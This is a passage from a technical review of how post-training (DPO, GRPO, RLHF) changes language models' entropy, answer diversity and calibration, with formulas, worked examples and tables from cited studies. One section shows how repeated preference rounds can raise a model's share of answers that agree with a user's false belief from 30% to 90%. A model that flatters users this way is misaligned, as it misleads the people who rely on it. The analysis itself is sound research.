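The gains are small, and the figures are not very consistent with each other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two win rates imply about 55% for the last comparison. The third model also had more training than the others. Since the intervention was to improve the chosen answers, the experiment provides little evidence about where to apply the negative updates.

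The theory in the same paper suggests that choosing the best of several samples helps most when the model is far from its goal. In a simplified setting with numbers in place of texts, choosing the best sample strengthens the gradient and increases the curvature of the loss when the model's error is large. Close to the goal, the curvature is at most about three quarters of its value with ordinary sampling, so the benefit is no longer clear.

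### One policy-gradient step

Reinforcement learning can use sampled answers without forming pairs. The model writes an answer y, and training multiplies the gradient of log π(y) by the answer's advantage, a(y), which is its reward minus the current average reward. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one less likely.

To see what this does to entropy, suppose each answer has its own adjustable logit. If training pushes up answer y with step size η, the logit of y rises by η × a(y) × (1 − p(y)), and the logit of every other answer i changes by −η × a(y) × p(i). Averaged over all the answers the model might sample, the change in each logit is

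Δz(i) = η × p(i) × a(i)

because the advantages average to zero. For a small step, the change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(i) × log p(i) × Δ log p(i) = −Cov(log p, Δ log p)

The covariance is taken over the model's own answers. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives this derivation. Putting in the logit changes gives

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × a)

The simpler formula −η × Cov(log p, a) applies to the natural policy gradient, which changes each log-probability in proportion to the answer's advantage. In both cases, entropy falls when high rewards go mostly to answers that are already likely.

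The next table shows the effect of one average step with η = 1 on three answers, A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. In each row, only one answer is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0.

| Correct answer | Probabilities after the step | Predicted change in entropy | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76, 0.15, 0.08 | −0.099 | −0.102 |
| B | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | +0.066 | +0.062 |
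| C | 0.68, 0.20, 0.11 | +0.032 | +0.032 |

If the model usually gets a question right, training on that question resembles the row in which A is correct. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that strictly on-policy training can therefore reduce entropy too, and that it does so more when the starting model already favours the right answers.

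A real network shares its parameters between answers, so the exact formula of Petrenko and colleagues weights every pair of answers by how much their gradients overlap. They recover the simple weighting by assuming that the gradients of different answers don't overlap. That assumption can't hold exactly, because the gradients of the log-probabilities, weighted by probability, always sum to zero, so if none overlapped, they would all be zero. The calculation with adjustable logits gives the same weighting without this assumption, but it is also only an approximation to a real model.

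### Rewards, penalties and repeated updates

Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on both the token's probability and its advantage. *BAPO* (2025) counts a token as likely if its log-probability is above the model's average, so only A is likely in the example. Entropy falls when training rewards a likely token or penalises an unlikely one, and rises in the other two cases. Squeezing is the case where training penalises an unlikely token.

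In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. To separate rewards from penalties, they trained only on tokens with positive advantages in some runs and only on tokens with negative advantages in others. They also varied the number of updates on each batch of samples. The first update changes the model, so the rest of the batch is slightly off-policy.

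| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy in mathematics | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Only positive advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only negative advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

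Jin and colleagues conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of the fall in entropy. Their runs support this for their model, but it isn't true in general. In the example where A is correct, the penalties on B and C would lower entropy even without the reward for A. Penalties probably raised entropy in the experiment because even a wrong answer consists mostly of tokens to which the model assigned fairly high probability.

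Repeated updates on the same batch amplified the effect of the first update. With the usual settings, entropy fell faster when there were more updates per batch. When Jin and colleagues changed the clipping limits so that entropy rose, more updates made it rise faster.

Clipping stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model sampled the batch. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before its reward stops having any effect, while one at 0.80 can rise to 0.96. Raising the upper limit to 28% gives rare successful tokens more room. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits biases the measured change in probability upwards, so rewarded tokens hit their limit too early and penalised ones too late. Some loss of entropy may therefore come from rounding rather than from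 the rewards or the target.

It is less clear how much entropy a developer should try to preserve. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that in runs without entropy control, performance R rose as entropy H fell, following R = −a × e^H + b. But when Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value, accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving and ended higher than without entropy control.

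Limiting updates on tokens where log-probability and advantage are both high has also had mixed results. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, reports that one such method, KL-Cov, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2. In Jin and colleagues' experiments at 7 billion parameters, it scored 43.5% in mathematics, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 45.0%. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that with another variant, GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero early in training but the model still solved 71% of a set of mathematics problems, so low entropy alone doesn't show that training has failed.

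### Negative updates in GRPO

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the values are 0.58 and −1.73, so the penalty for a mistake grows as mistakes become rarer. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

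Learning dynamics are harder to follow in GRPO than in DPO because the answers, and the proportion that are correct, change in every round. Step sizes also differ between tokens, because GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling, and clipping can set the gradient to zero. Ren therefore examines which tokens in a group of answers raise or lower the probability of the group's correct answers, instead of tracking fixed texts.

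For a token v in any sampled answer and a token w in a correct one, he approximates the influence of v on w by

advantage of v × (residual of v · residual of w) × (hidden embedding of v · hidden embedding of w)

where each dot is an inner product and the residual is the predicted distribution minus the actual token. Suppose two similar contexts each allow only "9" with probability 0.6 and "8" with 0.4. If both answers continue with "9", the inner product of the residuals is 0.32, so a penalty on one lowers the other. If the wrong answer continues with "8", the product is −0.48 and the penalty helps the correct answer.

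The harmful penalties fall mainly on correct steps inside wrong answers. In one of Ren's examples, the model must count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 when it selects the odd ones, so it counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as strongly as the omission, although a correct answer contains the same list.

As a result, correct answers may gain too little probability or even lose some, which Ren calls lazy likelihood displacement. He sampled eight answers to each of 40 mathematics questions and made one large update. For most questions, the correct answers gained much more probability when he ignored the wrong ones. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* proves that every sampled answer becomes less likely if the gradients of the penalised answers are long enough and overlap sufficiently with all the others. The same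 kind of overlap makes chosen answers less likely in DPO, so sampling from the current model doesn't prevent it.

Ren's score also predicts which questions are most affected. For two small Qwen models, the ten questions with the highest scores included five and six of the ten with the most displacement. Random rankings would have found about two. (The random figures imply that only 57 and 47 of the 100 questions entered the comparison, perhaps because the others had no mixture of right and wrong answers.)

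The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), weakens or removes the penalty on tokens whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. The table shows average scores across five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

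The averages improve for every model, but they give small tests a lot of weight. For the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all the gain comes from about six additional problems on two competition tests, and its scores fell on two of the three other benchmarks. The evidence that NTHR protects correct answers is stronger than the evidence that it improves reasoning. Dropping all the wrong answers lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.1 to 39.8, which suggests that penalizing them also helps.

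### Repeated rounds and existing biases

Developers can repeat preference training by letting each new model write the answers for the next round. If every round uses the same rewards and takes the previous model as its reference, the optimum after t rounds is

π_t(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(t × r(x, y)/β)

Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore have the same target as one round with β = 0.1. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but it no longer keeps the model close to the original.

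Replacing the reference model with the newly trained model after each round can make a small bias large. In the earlier sycophancy example, 30% of answers agreed with a false belief, and raters preferred agreement in 52.5% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, the share of agreeing answers rises to 54% after one round, 76% after two and 90% after three. If the developer keeps the original reference model, the optimum stays at 54% no matter how many rounds follow.

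Kim and colleagues prove a related result for their simplified model, where the reward has a single best answer. If the starting variance and β are both 1, the variance of the model's answers falls to 1/3 after one round, 1/5 after two and 1/21 after ten. The distance between the average answer and the best one shrinks by the same factors. They present this as evidence that online DPO converges. Convergence is desirable if the reward is right, but with a biased reward the model would converge just as reliably on the wrong answer, and its answers would still lose their variety.

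Measurements from language models are harder to interpret. In an early experiment, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write answers, judge them itself and train on the resulting pairs with DPO. Over two rounds, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from about 10% to 20%, and its answers became more than twice as long. This is consistent with a growing bias towards length. The benchmark's judge also tends to favour long answers, which may account for part of the measured improvement. But the longer answers may also have been more complete. Controlling for length and using an independent judge in each round would help to separate these explanations.

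## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage

Researchers measure diversity by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. Post-training (all training after pretraining) usually makes those answers more alike. How much diversity is lost, and at which stage, depends on the model, the task and the kind of diversity measured.

### Measures of variety

Karouzos and colleagues use four measures, which they calculate for each prompt and then average.

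| Measure | Calculation | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Distinct runs of one to five tokens in all the answers together, divided by the number expected from random tokens | Higher means more varied wording |
| Semantic diversity | 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning) | 0 if all answers mean the same, near 1 if they are unrelated |
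| Logical diversity | 1 minus the average of P(entailment) − P(contradiction) between answers, as estimated by a classifier | 0 if the answers imply each other, above 1 if contradictions outweigh entailments |
| Vendi score | Exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1 | Effective number of distinct answers, from 1 to the number sampled |

Two sets of answers can have the same average distance between answers but different structures. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are identical and the last is unrelated. Then 15 of the 120 pairs differ, so semantic diversity is 0.125, and the Vendi score is 1.26. If all 16 answers differ slightly and every pair has a similarity of 0.875, semantic diversity is still 0.125, but the Vendi score is 1.97.

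Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. It depends on both accuracy and variety. For example, suppose two models each get half of their attempts right. A model that always solves the same half of the problems has a pass@16 of 50%, while one with an even chance on every problem has a pass@16 of nearly 100%.

More entropy doesn't always mean more benefit from repeated attempts. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three SFT checkpoints on mathematics problems:

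| Amount of SFT | Token entropy | Correct on one attempt | Gain from repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

The checkpoint with the highest entropy gained less from repeated attempts than the one with moderate entropy, presumably because much of its variety was wrong answers.

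Token-level and answer-level diversity can move in opposite directions. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), SFT made Qwen2.5-Math-7B branch more often between possible next tokens and solve more problems when given many attempts, but its answers became less diverse. Reinforcement learning reduced answer diversity further. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) also found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two kinds of diversity differently.

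### The Olmo 3 stage study

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of stages, using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They tested 13 checkpoints: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six versions of RL-Zero, which goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The 15 tasks included summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and removed Think's reasoning before measuring diversity, so the results describe only the final answers.

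The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 overall, and from 6.9 to 2.6 for stories. A judge model still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

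All checkpoints used a sampling temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model. The lower temperature reduced the base model's semantic diversity by only about 11%, so it can't explain the gap.

### Training data or training method?

Karouzos and colleagues link the stage at which a model loses the most diversity to its training data. The answers in Think's SFT data came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. Think lost the most diversity, 78–80%, on XSum news summaries, one set of questions about contested values, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

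But Instruct's SFT starts from the Think checkpoint, which has already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, so the −38 in the table is the sum of a large loss and a partial recovery. The semantic diversity scores for some of the tasks show what happened next:

| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.083 |
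| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.223 | 0.075 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.218 | 0.068 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.225 |

On 11 of the 15 tasks, DPO left Instruct less diverse than the Think checkpoint it had started from. DPO may reduce whatever diversity a model has. It may also have revived habits from the earlier SFT that the second SFT had only partly masked. The preference pairs may also be a cause, because one model wrote many of the chosen answers. Running the Instruct SFT directly on the base model, followed by the same DPO, would help separate these explanations.

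Think and Instruct also differ in several other ways, including the number of writers, the presence of reasoning and the types of task, so Karouzos and colleagues call for experiments that change only the data. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) comes closer. It trains models on either diverse or similar reasoning traces, gives them the same reinforcement learning, and reports that diverse traces lead to better generalisation.

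The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because most of these models changed little. They solved 50–61% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and their stories were about as good as the base model's. The type of reward also seems to matter. Models trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, compared with 88% for those trained on code rewards.

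One code model improved much more, from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5% on the HumanEval programming test. The diversity of all its answers rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but the diversity of its correct answers fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

### Variety among correct answers

A model's answers can become less diverse because it stops making varied mistakes. To check whether correct answers also became more alike, Karouzos and colleagues also calculated semantic diversity for correct answers alone, on prompts with at least two correct answers.

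| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Think, all | Think, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 0.101 | 0.087 |
| IFEval (explicit constraints) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.058 |

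Correct answers became more alike on every task in the table. According to Karouzos and colleagues, this accounts for 83% of the total loss of diversity on IFEval, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The averages in the table imply larger shares for the final Think model, of 95% on IFEval, about 70% in mathematics and 65% on MBPP.

These comparisons don't always cover the same problems. A weak model gets two correct answers mainly on easy problems, which may have fewer possible solutions, so the comparisons could understate the base model's diversity. The HumanEval comparison is especially uncertain because the paper reports two very different accuracies for the base model, 1.6% and 18%.

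Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, on a scale where 0 means identical. Even within programming, the loss of alternative solutions depended on the benchmark. On MBPP, structural diversity fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval it barely changed, falling from 0.59 to 0.53 in Think and staying at 0.59 in Instruct.

Preference finetuning can also increase useful variety by making more of the answers good. A model that writes five different readable stories offers more choice than one that writes ten different stories, only two of them readable. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that preference-tuned models had more diversity among high-quality outputs. This is consistent with the Olmo results, because the number of distinct good answers can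 rise while the average distance between them falls.

### Repeated attempts and majority votes

Lower diversity doesn't necessarily make repeated attempts less successful. The results for Instruct on geometry problems show this:

| Checkpoint | Semantic diversity | Correct on first attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.198 | 20.5% | 50.3% |
| After SFT | 0.179 | 26.5% | 61.0% |
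| After DPO | 0.096 | 23.0% | 54.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.101 | 42.6% | 63.3% |

DPO nearly halved diversity and lowered both success rates. Reinforcement learning then raised both success rates to their highest values, but diversity hardly recovered. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%) but lower over 16 attempts (95.7% vs. 98.2%).

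Majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 sampled answers, can also improve accuracy. On GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's near-identical answers, but Think was already right 93% of the time, so voting could add at most 7 points.

Comparing models with equal accuracy is more convincing. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics each solved about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's. Voting, which selects the most common of a model's answers, raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7. On TruthfulQA, voting made all the models slightly worse because their most common answer was often the misconception.

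### Does written reasoning cause the narrowing?

Think's written reasoning might lead it to the same conclusion on every attempt. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each answer with an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer directly. They found that diversity did not recover and concluded that the collapse must be in the model's weights.

Their results support this for most tasks, but not for summarisation:

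| Task | Diversity: base | Think | Think without reasoning | Win rate: Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

On TL;DR, removing the reasoning restored most of the lost diversity, but the summaries became much worse, as measured by win rate against reference summaries, so some of the added variety is probably errors. For stories, diversity rose from 0.199 to 0.245 with little loss of quality. Diversity didn't change on GSM8K, and it fell from 0.117 to 0.060 on HumanEval. Averaged over all 15 tasks, it rose from about 0.12 to 0.14, still far below the base model's 0.32.

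The model had also never learned to answer with an empty reasoning section. A fairer test would be to train two models on the same final answers, one with reasoning and one without.

### The first controlled comparison

Before Olmo 3, the main evidence came from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO against a reward model, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much less diverse in wording and meaning after PPO than after SFT, but their logical diversity did not change noticeably.

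Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. RLHF reduced this diversity too, though by much less. Choosing the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model did not reduce it, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop. In a separate test of instruction following, they found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures don't work well on long answers.

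Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline and did not compare it with the pretrained model, so their study could not have detected a loss of diversity at SFT. Slocum and colleagues nevertheless cite it for the view that SFT doesn't reduce diversity. West and Potts compared base models with aligned ones and concluded in 2025 that the base models were better at randomness and creativity.

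### Similarity between different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models also produce similar outputs, which would limit how much variety sampling from several models can restore. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. They describe the results as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

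Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. In answers from 43 models in the original study, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers were therefore even more concentrated than two equal clusters would be.

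The effective number of metaphors (the exponential of the entropy) depends on which answers you include. It was 6.2 across all answers, but some models gave several metaphors in one answer. Among answers with only one metaphor, it was 1.9. Time was also one of the least diverse of the 12 topics in the new test.

The original study counts two answers as convergent if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. It compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answer pairs that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't account for all of their similarity.

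Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know how much more varied people's answers would be. The studies also didn't compare models before and after each training stage, so the similarity between finished models could come from preference finetuning, shared pretraining data, or SFT on answers written by the same few models.

### Narrow defaults and lost steerability

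A model that usually expresses one view may still be able to express another when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call the tendency to express one view default collapse, and measure the ability to express another as steerability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They used separate training runs to favour each side of six such contrasts.

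Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with SFT. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF. With SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data, including questions about work and family, two topics that the training data left out.

With more training or a weaker KL penalty, the models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. On multiple-choice questions, they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction. This ability declined later in free text, where some checkpoints could still argue for a view they no longer chose on multiple-choice questions.

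Dierking and colleagues calculated the objective exactly over the available options, so a failure to sample rare views during training can't explain the loss of diversity under RLHF. Diversity also fell on prompts with explicit instructions, although training used ordinary questions.

To find out why steering failed, the researchers asked the models which answer expressed the requested value. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify the right answer. Much less often, the model understood the instruction but didn't follow it. Further finetuning on identification questions alone restored much of the steerability and left most of the default preference in place. A developer could therefore keep a default preference without giving up the alternatives. However, these experiments used deliberately one-sided data, and a commercial model trains on a much broader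 mixture.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Some uses of language models, such as simulating a survey, need correct proportions as well as variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When the prompt told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of requests. When asked to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A all 200 times.

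The paper measures such errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, always answering A gives a distance of 0.3. Over five targets, the average distance was 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one sampled answer per request and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution. The 0.03 is less impressive than it looks because the model can largely repeat proportions given in the prompt.

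An opinion survey is a better test because the model has to estimate the proportions itself. Simulating one respondent at a time gave a distance of 0.46 from the real results, while asking directly for the distribution gave 0.22. In 57% of the persona-question pairs that the researchers ran 50 times, every run produced the same answer. Changing the question wording and the order of the options reduced the simulated survey's error by 21%.

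The usual sampling controls can't fix this. For some targets, the logit of the most likely answer was at least 14 higher than that of the next. A 70–30 split between the two would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

The paper also compares pretrained and finetuned models on five simple distributions. The next table gives their average distance from the target.

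| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | not tested | not tested | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | not tested | not tested | 0.54 |

The base models were far from perfect, and all three in the lower rows failed on both targets with five unequal options. But instruction training made the errors larger in every family. Further pretraining did not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen base model pretrained further on trillions of tokens of other data, had an average distance of 0.168.

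In another test, the researchers scaled the weight changes from finetuning before adding them to the base model. For OLMo 2, the distance rose from 0.236 with none of the SFT changes to 0.317 with all of them, and to 0.410 when they were scaled to 125%. This is good evidence that the finetuning update causes the failure, but it doesn't show whether the data or the training method is responsible, because the update reflects both.

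### Models that are too varied

Less diversity can be an improvement if the model was too varied to begin with. Suppose 90% of people solve a problem one way and 10% another way. Two randomly chosen people then use the same method 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If a model uses each method half the time, two of its answers use the same method only 50% of the time, so training it to match people should reduce its diversity.

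*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the model's rate of agreement by the human rate. In this example, the ratio is 0.50/0.82, or 0.61. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and one below 1 means it is too varied.

On three opinion surveys, three of the four small instruction-tuned models tested, all from the Gemma and Qwen families, had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the ratios were based on the similarity of program structures instead of exact agreement, and they initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

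Errors from a small dataset can make a model's answers too uniform even if the errors cancel out across training runs. Suppose people split evenly between two answers. One training run might produce a 70–30 split and another a 30–70 split. The runs average to the correct 50–50 split, but two answers sampled from either model match 58% of the time instead of 50%. If the starting model's answers are too varied, incomplete training can leave them too varied.

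Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two rates of agreement is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the difference to 0.1. Once the divergence reaches 1, the bound is uninformative, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The divergence is likely to be that large for long answers, where small differences at each token add up.

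These results fit the Olmo 3 study if SFT brings the variety of a model's answers closer to that of its training data. SFT can restore variety when the training answers come from many people and remove it when they come from two related models.

### What an explanation has to fit

In the Olmo 3 study, answers lost more diversity in meaning than in wording. For stories, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of this rise may come from less repetition within each answer, because the measure counts distinct phrases across all the answers together. Lexical diversity fell on some tasks, from 0.45 to 0.32 on GSM8K and from 0.57 to 0.46 on HumanEval. The squeezing effect makes next-token predictions more peaked, so on its own it should reduce lexical diversity on every task.

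Much of the diversity loss can also occur before preference training. Think fell 62 points during SFT, and the finetuned Mistral model samples worse although its published training recipe has no RLHF stage. Typicality bias in preference labels can't explain either result.

DPO sometimes increases diversity. In Instruct, DPO raised semantic diversity on GSM8K from 0.105 to 0.141. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.078. In Think, DPO slightly increased diversity on algebra, geometry and MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct a distribution that SFT has narrowed.

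When Kirk and colleagues increased β, the coefficient on the KL penalty, summaries of the same post became less diverse and their quality fell. If a concentrated optimum caused the loss of diversity, a larger β should have preserved more diversity, because it keeps the optimum closer to the SFT model. The runs may not have come close to their optimum, in which case the optimum alone can't predict how much diversity a trained model keeps.

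## How confidence and calibration change

Researchers often measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers to the same question agree. A loss of diversity can therefore make a model look more certain without making it right more often. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if the reverse is true. The size of the change after preference training depends heavily on how researchers measure confidence.

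### Three measures of confidence

To measure a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probability of each option letter as the next token and divide it by the total for all the option letters. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the model's confidence in A is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. The remaining 0.25 is on other tokens, such as a word that starts a sentence.

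For open questions, confidence is the share of sampled answers that agree in meaning, such as 70% if 35 of 50 samples name Paris.

The third measure is the confidence that the model states in words, as a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". A related method, P(True), measures the probability that the model assigns to the token "true" when asked whether a given answer is correct.

These measures can disagree for the same model and question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users see only the generated text, so they rely on stated confidence and hedges, whatever the underlying probabilities are.

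### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence. In each bin it takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 55% | 0.05 |
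| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 60% | 0.10 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 96% | 76% | 0.20 |

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.14

The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. Its average confidence is 79% and its accuracy is 67%. ECE is always at least the difference between these two averages, which here is 0.12.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins, and it can be low even when confidence is useless. If a model that is right 67% of the time stated 67% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help readers decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore often report AUROC as well, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

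### Base models and finished models

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that pretrained models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that calibration got worse after RLHF. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results.

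Independent measurements still show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. It tested the finished models with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

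| Measure of confidence | Base | Finished, no chat template | Finished, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

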